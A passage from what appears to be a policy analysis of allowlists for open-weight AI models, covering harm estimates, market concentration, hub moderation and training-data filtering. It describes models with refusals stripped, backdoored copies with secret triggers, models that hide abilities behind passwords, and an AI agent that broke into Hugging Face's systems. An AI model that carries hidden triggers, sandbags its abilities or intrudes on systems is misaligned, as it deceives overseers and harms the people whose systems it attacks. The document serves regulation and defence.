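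Voluntary compliance would probably be poor. Xu and colleagues found that, for five known security flaws in Ollama, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running vulnerable versions were ever upgraded in place. The study would miss owners who upgraded after moving to a new address. Even so, people who don't fix a flaw that endangers their own machine are unlikely to consult a list of approved models.

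### Companies that sell uncensored models

A company that openly sells access to uncensored models is easier to regulate than an anonymous uploader. 10a Labs describes one such company that offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and several it advertises as uncensored. Its basic uncensored language model costs $0.20 per million input tokens. The company commissioned an earlier uncensored model from a well-known producer and reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests.

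The commissioned model has unusually clear provenance because the company has publicly named the parent model, the producer and the general method. A rule that required only a known origin and an honest record of changes could admit it, even though it refuses almost no requests. The list's operators would also have to set a safety standard to exclude it.

If the law did set such a standard, the company would have a lot to lose by ignoring it, because it has a public name and paying customers. Many similar businesses could comply without closing. Of the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues identified, 71% already offered at least one closed or safety-trained model as an alternative. About the same share charged for access through credits or subscriptions, which gives payment companies some influence over those applications.

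Customers could still go elsewhere. At least 77 projects on GitHub use the company's service or the model it commissioned, and one of them imitates a known criminal chatbot. That model's weights are public, so a programmer who lost access to the service could download them. People who can't run a model themselves would have fewer choices, at least until a similar service opened in another country.

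Some operators would also try to hide which models they run. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users renamed two uncensored models, apparently to conceal their origin. An inspector could not identify such models from the names shown to users, and would have to examine the service's servers or test its answers.

### Careless and deceived deployers

The hospital in the earlier example, by contrast, wants its model to refuse dangerous requests, and its managers can decide what staff install. If a reviewer finds that fine-tuning has weakened the refusals, the hospital can go back to the base model or repair the fine-tuned one. It has no reason to look for another unsafe model, so hardly any of the harm would reappear elsewhere.

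This works only if the reviewer tests the model. A lineage rule would admit the hospital's model because of its parent, and a publisher rule would admit it because of the hospital's name. In both cases the list might make matters worse, since staff could take approval to mean that somebody had checked the refusals.

An allowlist helps most clearly against deception, as with the fake OpenAI model of May 2026. Victims of such fakes want to follow the rule, and they are unlikely to meet the same harm in another form because the list would direct them to the genuine model.

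Small deployers would benefit least from an allowlist, because most have nobody to maintain one for them. People who run models at home can be as careless as any firm, and the exposed servers suggest that many are. They might follow a list if their software applied it automatically, but few would look one up.

### An illustrative estimate

A simple formula can combine these considerations:

harm averted = Σ (harm share × share bound × compliance × share not displaced)

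The sum runs over the three routes to harm. Harm share is the fraction of all harm from unlisted derivatives that comes through one route. Share bound is the fraction of that harm caused by deployers the rule covers, and compliance is the fraction of those deployers who comply with the rule. Share not displaced is the fraction of those who comply that don't then cause the same harm with another model.

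The rates below are invented to illustrate the calculation. No study has measured them.

| Route | Share bound | Compliance | Share not displaced | Harm averted on this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| Accident | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 64.8% |
| Deception | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 64.8% |

If malicious use causes 60% of the harm, accidents 30% and deception 10%, the list averts 0.6 × 0.015 + 0.4 × 0.648 = 0.268, or about 27% of the harm. If the split is 90%, 8% and 2%, it averts 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.648 = 0.078, or about 8%. In the second case, more than four-fifths of the reduction comes from accidents and deception, which cause a tenth of the harm.

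The right split between accidents and malicious use depends on how one weighs harms. Accidents might make up most incidents, because many firms fine-tune models and few test them afterwards. But malicious use will account for most of the harm if one severe attack counts for more than thousands of bad answers. For help with a biological weapon, even the 90% figure is probably too low, because building one is almost always deliberate.

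The formula also assumes that the list excludes the harmful models. If reviewers catch only half of the models that have accidentally lost their refusal behavior, the 27% falls to about 17%. A pure lineage rule would admit all four derivatives, so the benefit would be close to zero.

This calculation excludes harm from recognised models. If unlisted derivatives caused a quarter of all the harm from open models, averting 27% of that quarter would reduce the total by about 7%. The South Korean attacks would fall in the other three-quarters, the harm from recognised models.

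### How far friction could help

The strongest argument for an allowlist is that the estimate understates its effect on malicious users. Many of them are casual users who take whatever model is easy to find, and some would stop if setting one up took an afternoon.

There is some evidence for this. As described earlier, the growth in applications built on stripped models followed ease of installation more closely than the supply of models. Hughes and colleagues report encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream products limit new kinds of harm in the cybercrime underground. They distinguish harms that take specialist effort from those that a product makes possible immediately, such as the sexualised pictures of real people that users made without consent in early 2026 with Grok's image generator. A provenance rule would not have stopped this, because Grok's developer is well known,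 but the episode suggests that convenience increases casual abuse.

A government could make unlisted models harder to use by applying the allowlist to companies that operate between a model and its users. An app store could require developers to name the model behind each app and remove apps that use an unlisted model. A messaging company could do the same for automated accounts. 10a Labs found 110 projects that connected uncensored models to Telegram, where people with no technical knowledge can use them through an ordinary chat.

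Cloud companies could also check their customers' servers for unlisted models. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting providers, and they suggest that these companies notify the affected customers. An exposed Ollama server gives a list of its models to anyone who asks, so a provider could compare the names with an allowlist. This check would miss renamed models and any model on a properly secured server, unless the provider inspected its customers' files.

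Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these measures raised the share of malicious use that the rule binds from 0.1 to 0.4, compliance from 0.5 to 0.8, and the share not displaced from 0.3 to 0.5. The list would then avert 16% of the harm from malicious use instead of 1.5%. The overall reduction in harm would rise from 27% to 36% under the 60/30/10 split, and from 8% to 21% under the 90/8/2 split.

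Supporters and sceptics should disagree mainly about whether friction could have that much effect. Sceptics can point out that the 52 applications in the study by Lin and colleagues were websites, which users can open without an app store. Friction may also weaken as software for running models gets easier to use.

An allowlist seems most useful against impulsive harms, such as a teenager making a sexual image of a classmate. It would probably do less to stop a thief who spends days breaking into banks, because the thief would put up with far more inconvenience to get around it.

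### What legitimate users would lose

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, but the records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

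The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials it referred to inside the company. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that OpenAI gave its own account five days after the disclosure, and that the attacker was one of OpenAI's models. An allowlist that trusted models because of who made them would have trusted the attacker and might have excluded the model that helped investigate the attack.

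The incident is a stronger argument against some allowlists than others. GLM-5.2 was an original release from a known developer, and the staff didn't need a stripped derivative. An allowlist that included Z.AI would have let them use GLM-5.2, but a ban on Chinese models would have blocked it.

Large models could be a problem for smaller firms. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 at about 753 billion parameters, which would need roughly 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each. A firm without enough hardware for that would need a compressed copy, which an exact-file rule would block unless someone had already approved it.

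Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack. An organisation with an allowlist could follow that advice by approving such a model in advance. If it waited until the attack began, it might face the week-long delay that many developers report for ordinary software.

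Other people, such as security testers and crime novelists, have good reasons to want models that really have lost their refusals. Researchers also need these models to study them, and Lin and colleagues tested 84. They classed only 14 of the 229 open-source applications in their study as malicious and described most of the rest as locally run tools with benign purposes. 10a Labs classed a quarter of its own, larger sample as malicious. The two teams used different search methods and different criteria, but both classed only a minority of applications as malicious.

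The largest burden would fall on people who have no interest in stripped models. Even if stripped models make up 5% of language model derivatives, the top of the range estimated earlier, a list that excluded every unreviewed derivative would exclude 19 others for each stripped one. The excluded models would include the volunteer's copy and the hospital's model.

An allowlist could reduce these problems by permitting unlisted models on isolated machines for security testing or research, with a named person responsible for each model. This would work well inside a company, where managers know who does what. Under a national rule, somebody would have to decide which applicants were genuine testers, since criminals could apply too.

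## Would a list of recognised models favour the largest providers?

A list of recognised models would probably favour large providers, because approving a model costs about as much whether it has a hundred users or a million. The size of the advantage would depend on who pays for the review, what the reviewers check and whether they also sell models. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI, so the best evidence comes from other regulations, mainly the European Union's privacy law.

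### Four sources of advantage

Suppose testing and approving a model costs $20,000, whoever made it. That is $200 per user if the hospital's fine-tuned model from the earlier example has 100 users, but 2 cents per user if the base model has 1,000,000.

Updates widen the gap, because each new set of weights needs its own approval. Suppose the base model's developer releases four versions a year, and the hospital retrains its model on each of them and twice more to add new discharge summaries. The developer then needs four approvals a year and the hospital needs six.

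| | Hospital's model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of one approval, per user | $200 | $0.02 |
| Approvals a year | 6 | 4 |
| Yearly cost per user | $1,200 | $0.08 |

The hospital needs more approvals than the company whose model it uses, because it has to get approval for the company's updates as well as its own. It could save money by skipping some of the company's updates, but its doctors would then be using an older model with flaws the company may already have fixed.

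The example is simplified, because a large developer's tests would probably cost more than the hospital's, since a more capable model can do more kinds of damage. But fine-tuning a model can cost less than getting it approved, and the volunteer who gives away a 4-bit copy earns nothing from it to pay a fee.

For most company lists, the deployer pays for the review, so small developers don't have to. But reviewers with little time will start with the models that most of their colleagues request. The software also makes well-known developers easier to choose, as with the ready-made rule for trusted publishers described earlier, and managers can defend that choice more easily if something goes wrong.

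Some list-keepers compete with the developers they assess. Google and Microsoft, for example, both run model catalogues and sell models of their own. Civil society groups pointed out to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that the big cloud companies had no duty to host open models and could favour their own (*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, in the NTIA's 2024 report on open weights). A list-keeper could also hurt a rival's model without rejecting it, by reviewing it slowly or repeatedly requesting documents, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from genuine caution.

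### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. It gave websites a reason to reconsider their suppliers, much as an allowlist would give deployers a reason to reconsider their models, although the GDPR doesn't create a list of approved companies.

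Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018 and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and measuring visits. A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

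The rise did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that websites caused it by their choice of suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large suppliers for their better products or lower legal risk. A hospital choosing between a famous company's model and an unknown developer's could reason the same way.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. Such effects may be temporary, or websites may have stopped worrying about fines because European regulators issued few that year. In advertising, the area that regulators examined most closely, concentration was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. A strictly enforced allowlist might therefore have a more lasting effect than the overall figure suggests. The long-run figures are less certain than the one-week figures, because websites' use of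 suppliers was already growing before the law.

The study also found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than websites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that this was because fines depended on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine for little gain. Heavy fines for running an unlisted model could similarly push deployers towards the providers that look safest, even where the list permits others.

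*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), however, found that the market did not become more concentrated. It estimates that the law left websites with 14.79% fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. The average website dropped about two trackers from large providers and almost none from small ones. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) concludes that smaller firms are increasingly disadvantaged, but it bases this on the 17% figure, so it is not separate evidence.

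The websites themselves also fared differently by size. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined 5,790 affected sites and found small ones vulnerable. The effect did not rise or fall steadily with size, but the overall pattern was consistent with pressure towards concentration.

Evidence about new products is more worrying. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Users therefore lost apps they would have wanted, even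 though many of the lost apps may have had few users.

Like the people who make derivatives, app developers include many individuals and small firms with few users over whom to spread a fixed cost. The comparison is otherwise weaker, because the GDPR imposed continuing duties on how apps handled data, whereas an allowlist would impose a test and a wait before anyone could use the product. The study also measured how many apps entered and left the market, and the biggest apps do not necessarily gain share when there are fewer small ones.

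Code signing and app-store review would be closer precedents, but there seems to be no comparable study of how either changed the mix of developers. The signature counts described earlier show that almost everyone who publishes on Maven Central can meet its signing requirement, but they leave out any small developers who never published there because of it.

### What open weights do for competition

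The NTIA report explains why the market for AI models tends towards a few large firms. Training an advanced model is very expensive, while copying it costs little, so a company that is already successful can spend more on the next model and pull further ahead. NTIA cites a cost of about $100 million to train GPT-4 and Meta's plan to spend more than $7 billion on processors in 2024.

NTIA doubted that open weights would change much among the companies training the most advanced models. It expected more benefit for start-ups and other businesses that could fine-tune an existing model instead of paying to build one. They would also depend less on an established developer that might cut off their access if they became a threat. A list that excluded unreviewed derivatives would hurt these businesses most, because the models they fine-tune are derivatives.

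The doubt about the most advanced models has held up less well. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reports that a preliminary score on an index of many benchmarks put it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google and Meta. Restrictions on open models can now protect the largest developers from a direct competitor as well as from small firms that adapt their models.

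Concentration could also weaken safety. NTIA warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products depend on one or a few models and share their failures. If an allowlist led most hospitals to the same approved model, a flaw the reviewers missed would affect all of them at once. Open weights don't automatically prevent this, because one open model could become just as dominant.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter on the government's options, also notes that even monitoring the risks of models would impose duties that could be costly for smaller companies. An allowlist would usually require more of them than monitoring.

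### Who wrote China's standards, and who has passed them

Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft China's safety standards for generative AI, and all three sell models. Large developers know which tests are practical, which is a good reason to consult them. But they could favour requirements they already meet, such as detailed records of training data that a small firm would have to assemble from scratch.

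The list doesn't appear to be closed to newcomers, based on the filing data. The number of filed services more than tripled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, and some recent entries come from outside the technology industry. However, the totals don't show how large each firm is, and one company can file several services. They also leave out firms that applied and failed, or never applied because of the cost.

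Registered applications, which use somebody else's filed model, grew from 26% of all entries at the end of 2024 to 38% in June 2026. Local registration is easier than a full filing, so the rules give small firms a reason to rent a filed developer's model instead of adapting an open one themselves. Many new products could then appear while a smaller group of firms supplied the underlying models. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since many firms may prefer to rent a model anyway.

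### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA, the dominant supplier of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue, so the purchase would give it both a signed catalogue and the largest hub. It is also the hub's largest contributor. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 500 NVIDIA models there and more than 200,000 companies that use the site.

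Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, continue to support other companies' chips and cloud services, and not require customers to use NVIDIA's hardware. These promises are clear, but a company can abandon them more easily than a condition imposed by a competition authority.

If Hugging Face later introduced a "recognised" label and hid unlabelled models by default, NVIDIA would set the criteria for its own 500 models and for everyone else's. It could also give its chips an advantage. An exact-file list needs a separate entry for each format, so NVIDIA might approve versions of a model prepared for a rival's chips more slowly than versions prepared for its own. Huang's announcement contains no plan for such a label, though it offers NVIDIA's help with safety and model evaluation.

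NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to keep the list broad. Fortune (2026) reports that people who download open models usually run them on NVIDIA's processors, so a thriving hub supports its chip sales. Excluding thousands of popular derivatives could cost it money. NVIDIA is probably more tempted to favour its own hardware than to exclude derivatives, since some of its rivals once had a stake in the hub. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed Hugging Face's most recent funding round.

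Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that NVIDIA's purchase of the company will spread power more widely. He says that companies selling access to closed models now hold much of the control, and that NVIDIA's support will strengthen the competition they face, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. He could be right even if the purchase weakened competition among chip makers.

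The US Justice Department has begun asking about both possibilities: whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the hub to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department still has time to object.

The questions are part of a broader investigation that began under President Biden. In *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, 鲍 adds that officials have also examined NVIDIA's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Specialists worried at the time that NVIDIA might restrict access to the software, and the company promised to keep it open. How well NVIDIA keeps that promise would be useful evidence of how it might treat Hugging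 Face. The investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

### Ball and Manidis on official warnings

A government can also favour established providers without publishing a list. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote a widely shared post about how the US government might respond. Ball had advised the White House on AI and was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot.

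In a post that Mowshowitz reprints in full, Ball guessed that the administration would decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Agencies could issue informal warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible hidden behaviours, until regulated companies stopped using the models. Ball wrote that the warnings "needn't be that well justified", but that they should not scare the big cloud companies away from hosting the models, because start-ups would then turn to less reliable hosts.

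Mowshowitz reports that in a widely shared reply, Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, read this as a call to "clear the American market of a cheaper frontier competitor". There are good grounds for suspicion, since Ball's employer would gain from such warnings, and the post explains how to make them effective but doesn't object to their weak justification. Phrases such as "happy middle ground" also sound more like advice than prediction.

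Mowshowitz thinks Manidis misread Ball's post. The passage on regulatory risk, one of six numbered points, begins with "I would guess" and ends with an assumption about what officials will do. Ball also wrote that open weights at this level of risk might be acceptable, and he had supported open models while in government. Even so, Mowshowitz describes the passage as partly a hint about how the White House could act if it decided it had to. The passage is therefore best read as a forecast that includes some advice, which explains why both sides could find support in it.

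The forecast was at least partly right. Within days, Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that some officials preferred to publicise possible hidden behaviours and weak security. Mowshowitz opposes a ban and says Ball does too.

Ball also argued that several federal departments had already sent a message to regulated companies by blocking Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, replied that Congress had voted openly to restrict only some uses of DeepSeek and had allowed waivers. The form of a restriction matters because a company can comply with or challenge a law that names a product and allows exceptions, but not a vague warning.

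*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, adds that the conduct the US government complained about involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights. If so, discouraging American firms from using the weights would be a poor remedy, whatever its effect on competition.

The size of that effect also depends on price. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, which Mowshowitz considered only modestly cheaper than the leading American models. But other companies can host an open model and compete on price, so American customers could lose more from a restriction than Moonshot's own prices suggest.

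### What the companies say about bans

NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter that July urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Huang led the effort and that Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

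Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that the company had never advocated such a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He wants to restrict chip sales to China, prevent large-scale copying of models through their answers, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

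NVIDIA's and Anthropic's positions partly fit their interests. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and tighter export controls would cost it sales. Anthropic sells closed models and already tests them, so compulsory testing would be less of a burden for it than for a newcomer. But it also publicly opposed a ban that would have removed some of its competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes both as wanting regulators to focus on specific risks.

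Critics suspect that closed developers want the benefits of a ban without asking for one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published days before OpenAI signed the letter, reports warnings from Trump adviser David Sacks and others that safety rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) suggests that some American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic but do very little to govern what the technology can do.

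Someone can also oppose a ban on open weights while supporting an allowlist that few small developers can join. The testing threshold is therefore the most important detail in Amodei's proposal. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but his statement leaves open how derivatives would be treated. If the hospital fine-tuned a very capable base model, its model might need the full set of tests even though the hospital is small.

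### Making approval cheaper

Supporters of allowlists can reply that signing a model costs almost nothing, because a hub can do it automatically when somebody uploads the files. This is a good answer to complaints about proving who published a model. It doesn't help much with the $20,000 in the example, which pays for testing that a signature can't replace.

Reviewers could lower the cost of testing by running the expensive capability tests mainly on the base model, since modified versions usually keep its capabilities. A derivative would need a cheaper check of what it refuses to do, plus further tests if its maker had added new abilities. If an automated check cost $50, the hospital's six approvals would cost $300 a year, or $3 per user instead of $1,200. A short check would miss many hidden behaviours, so this approach suits honest developers better than anonymous ones.

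A government could subsidise the tests, but it could afford to test every derivative only if the tests were cheap. People upload roughly 200 derivatives of Qwen a day. Testing them all would cost about $1.5 billion a year at $20,000 each, or about $3.7 million at $50 each. A sensible scheme might offer the cheap test to everyone and pay for deeper ones only when a hospital, school or similar organisation wants to use the model.

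### Helping unknown developers

Assurance could also help a small developer win customers. A cautious buyer who can't test models may choose the most familiar name. If an unknown developer's model has passed the same published tests as a famous company's, the buyer has a reason to consider it. This seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Johnson and colleagues report that websites' use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled after the GDPR. That shows regulation can create business for companies that help others comply, but not that it helps unknown companies that comply themselves.

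The benefit would also depend on whether the list covers approved publishers or tested models. Buyers learn nothing new about a small developer from a list of publishers that omits it, but that developer would have a way to compete if the list covered tested models and showed the results beside each one.

The list's operator needs to publish its criteria, because developers can't prepare for a secret test. India's short-lived permission rule had no published criteria, and small companies objected at once. The operator should also say who drafted the criteria and give reasons for each refusal. An appeal to someone who doesn't sell models would help a developer whose rival controls the list, particularly if the operator had to meet a deadline. But appeals take time and money, so large companies would probably use them more. Small suppliers can also miss a deadline because they hear of it too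 late, as may have happened with exceptions to the DeepSeek order.

### Competing list-keepers

If several organisations kept lists, no single company could shut a developer out. The market for tools that manage consent to website tracking offers a partial precedent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found fewer than 20 such tools before the GDPR, and Iubenda was used by more than 40% of the websites that had one. Newcomers quickly eroded its lead, and one, Cookiebot, later held about 25% to 28% of the market in countries under the GDPR. By 2021, however, few new tools were appearing, and the researchers thought the European market was close to saturated. New list-keepers might have their best chance in the first few years.

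Competition among assessors could also favour lenient ones, because some developers would look for the easiest test if they could choose who assessed their models. Websites have a similar incentive when they choose a consent tool, and may prefer one that persuades more visitors to accept tracking. Johnson and colleagues note that most sites asking for consent in 2018 in effect made visitors opt out, although the law set a stricter standard.

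Letting deployers choose the list would reduce this problem when a bad model would harm them directly. A hospital that wants a sound model has reason to pay for a strict reviewer and to drop one that approves bad models. But a company selling uncensored chatbots would choose the most permissive list, so a government that wanted to restrain such companies through competing lists would have to set a minimum standard for every list.

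## What could be used instead of an allowlist, or alongside it?

The alternatives to an allowlist control how a model behaves, what hubs distribute, what developers put into training data, or how a deployer supervises the finished product. They affect different people, so some could help with the malicious users whom an allowlist mostly misses.

| Measure | Where it helps most | Evidence so far | Main cost |
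|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each derivative | Accidents | Good for refusals, weak for hidden behaviour | A new test after every change |
| Removal by hubs | Deception and casual misuse | Some quick removals, but copies survive | Less access for researchers and security testers |
| Filtering training data | Misuse that needs specialist knowledge | Strong, but only in small models | Training a new model, which lacks some useful knowledge |
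| Tamper-resistant training | Possibly accidents | Independent tests defeated most defences | Sometimes weaker general abilities |
| Deployer's filters and monitoring | Accidents and misuse by customers | Little that concerns derivatives | Harmless requests blocked |
| Blocklists | Known malicious models | New versions often get past them | Constant updating |
| Export controls | Misuse of the largest models | Very little | Disruption for lawful users |

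### Admitting models by how they behave

Under a behaviour rule, reviewers test the exact files that a deployer wants to run, and they use the same tests whether an anonymous volunteer or a famous company made the files. They send the model harmful requests, measure its abilities and record the hash of the files they tested. If anyone changes the weights, the reviewers test again.

Testing a derivative is the best protection against accidents like the one in the earlier example, where the hospital may have weakened its model's refusals without noticing. A test would also catch the stripped copy if its model card omitted the missing safeguards.

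Reviewers have to measure refusals and abilities together. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that when one model was modified to give the most harmful answers possible, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%. Counting only refusals would make that model look very dangerous, although it had probably lost much of its ability to help anyone.

The tampered copy is much harder to catch. If its hidden behaviour appears on one ordinary request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests would miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the trigger is a secret phrase, even a million ordinary requests might never reveal it. Reviewers who have the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. Russinovich (2026) recounts in *Fool's Gold* that earlier researchers detected some hidden behaviours this way and sometimes reconstructed the trigger.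 But such behaviours can survive safety training, so further training does not reliably remove them.

For the tampered copy, checking the publisher's identity takes less work and is more reliable than any of these tests, but for the hospital's model, the tests are better on both counts. Deployers should use both methods if they have the resources.

Some behaviours appear only after a later modification, so reviewers need to test the version that the deployer will run. In one of Russinovich's experiments, a model was trained to write a harmless marker phrase only after its refusals were removed. It wrote the phrase in 0.55% of answers before the removal and 99.98% afterwards. A malicious developer could presumably do something similar with a harmful behaviour.

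Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above what its developer reported. Some researchers have built models that hide an ability until the user supplies a password, though a few correct examples were enough to unlock it. Reviewers should therefore try fine-tuning a model before concluding that it can't do something dangerous. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

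### Removing models from hubs

Hubs can act before a deployer sees a model, and a few accounts make most of the compressed copies. 10a Labs argues that a stripped model becomes available to application developers at scale only after someone compresses and republishes it. But closing whole accounts can also remove many ordinary models, because one of the largest accounts mostly publishes compressed copies of those.

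Hugging Face's rules already cover some models whose refusals have been removed. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The word "designed" makes the ban difficult to apply, because someone may have removed a model's refusals for attacks, fiction or research, and the purpose can't be determined from the weights.

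In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face was applying its policy unevenly. In early October, the site had removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader described a third version as built for offensive cybersecurity and said it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

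A hub could remove only the models that uploaders openly advertise for attacks. This takes little effort and barely affects legitimate users, but an uploader can publish the same weights again with a more discreet description. The hub would have to test models to judge the weights rather than the description, and Casper and colleagues note that large hubs already struggle to find models that break their policies.

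Stokel-Walker quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, who accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

The argument against removing these models is that they have lawful uses. Woodward also considers unrestricted models effective tools for professionals who investigate security flaws, according to a Chinese-language account of the same findings, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The developer of one program for removing safeguards claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, who helped to discover how refusal works inside models, wants people to be able to customise a model without removing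 all its safeguards. A model for security testers might then discuss attack code but still refuse to help with a nerve agent. This would suit honest testers, but anyone could remove the remaining refusals from a downloaded copy.

Models that one hub deletes may also turn up on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, the hub for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy. If all 5,000 models in the headline came from those deletions, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. The rest may be on other sites or private computers, but a model probably does less harm when it is harder to find.

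Malicious software is a simpler case, because no deployer wants it. Hugging Face disabled five malicious models after a scan found them in November 2026. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a copy of one was still available on another registry. Hubs could reduce this problem by sharing the hashes of malicious files with each other.

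### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can delete dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Every derivative then starts without that knowledge, including a stripped copy on a criminal's computer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data with models of 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their software first searched each document for terms linked to biological threats, and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need further checks. In one version, the researchers deleted all the other documents. In another, they used a small language model to check some of those documents and kept the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

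The filtered models did far worse on questions related to biological weapons, scoring near chance on one version of the test, with no noticeable loss in their other abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing material, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, which matters for deployers like the hospital.

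This is the most encouraging result for any safeguard on open weights, but 10,000 steps is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. A determined attacker could pay for a much longer run. Finding good training data might be harder than paying for the computing.

The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the researchers supplied a scientific text containing the answer. An added safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied texts. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right text could often read it without the model's help. That is reasonable when the answer is a single fact, but a model might still help a novice combine many texts.

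In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. A history article with one paragraph about a disease could stay in the data without that paragraph. Dangerous abilities are hard to measure in small models, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

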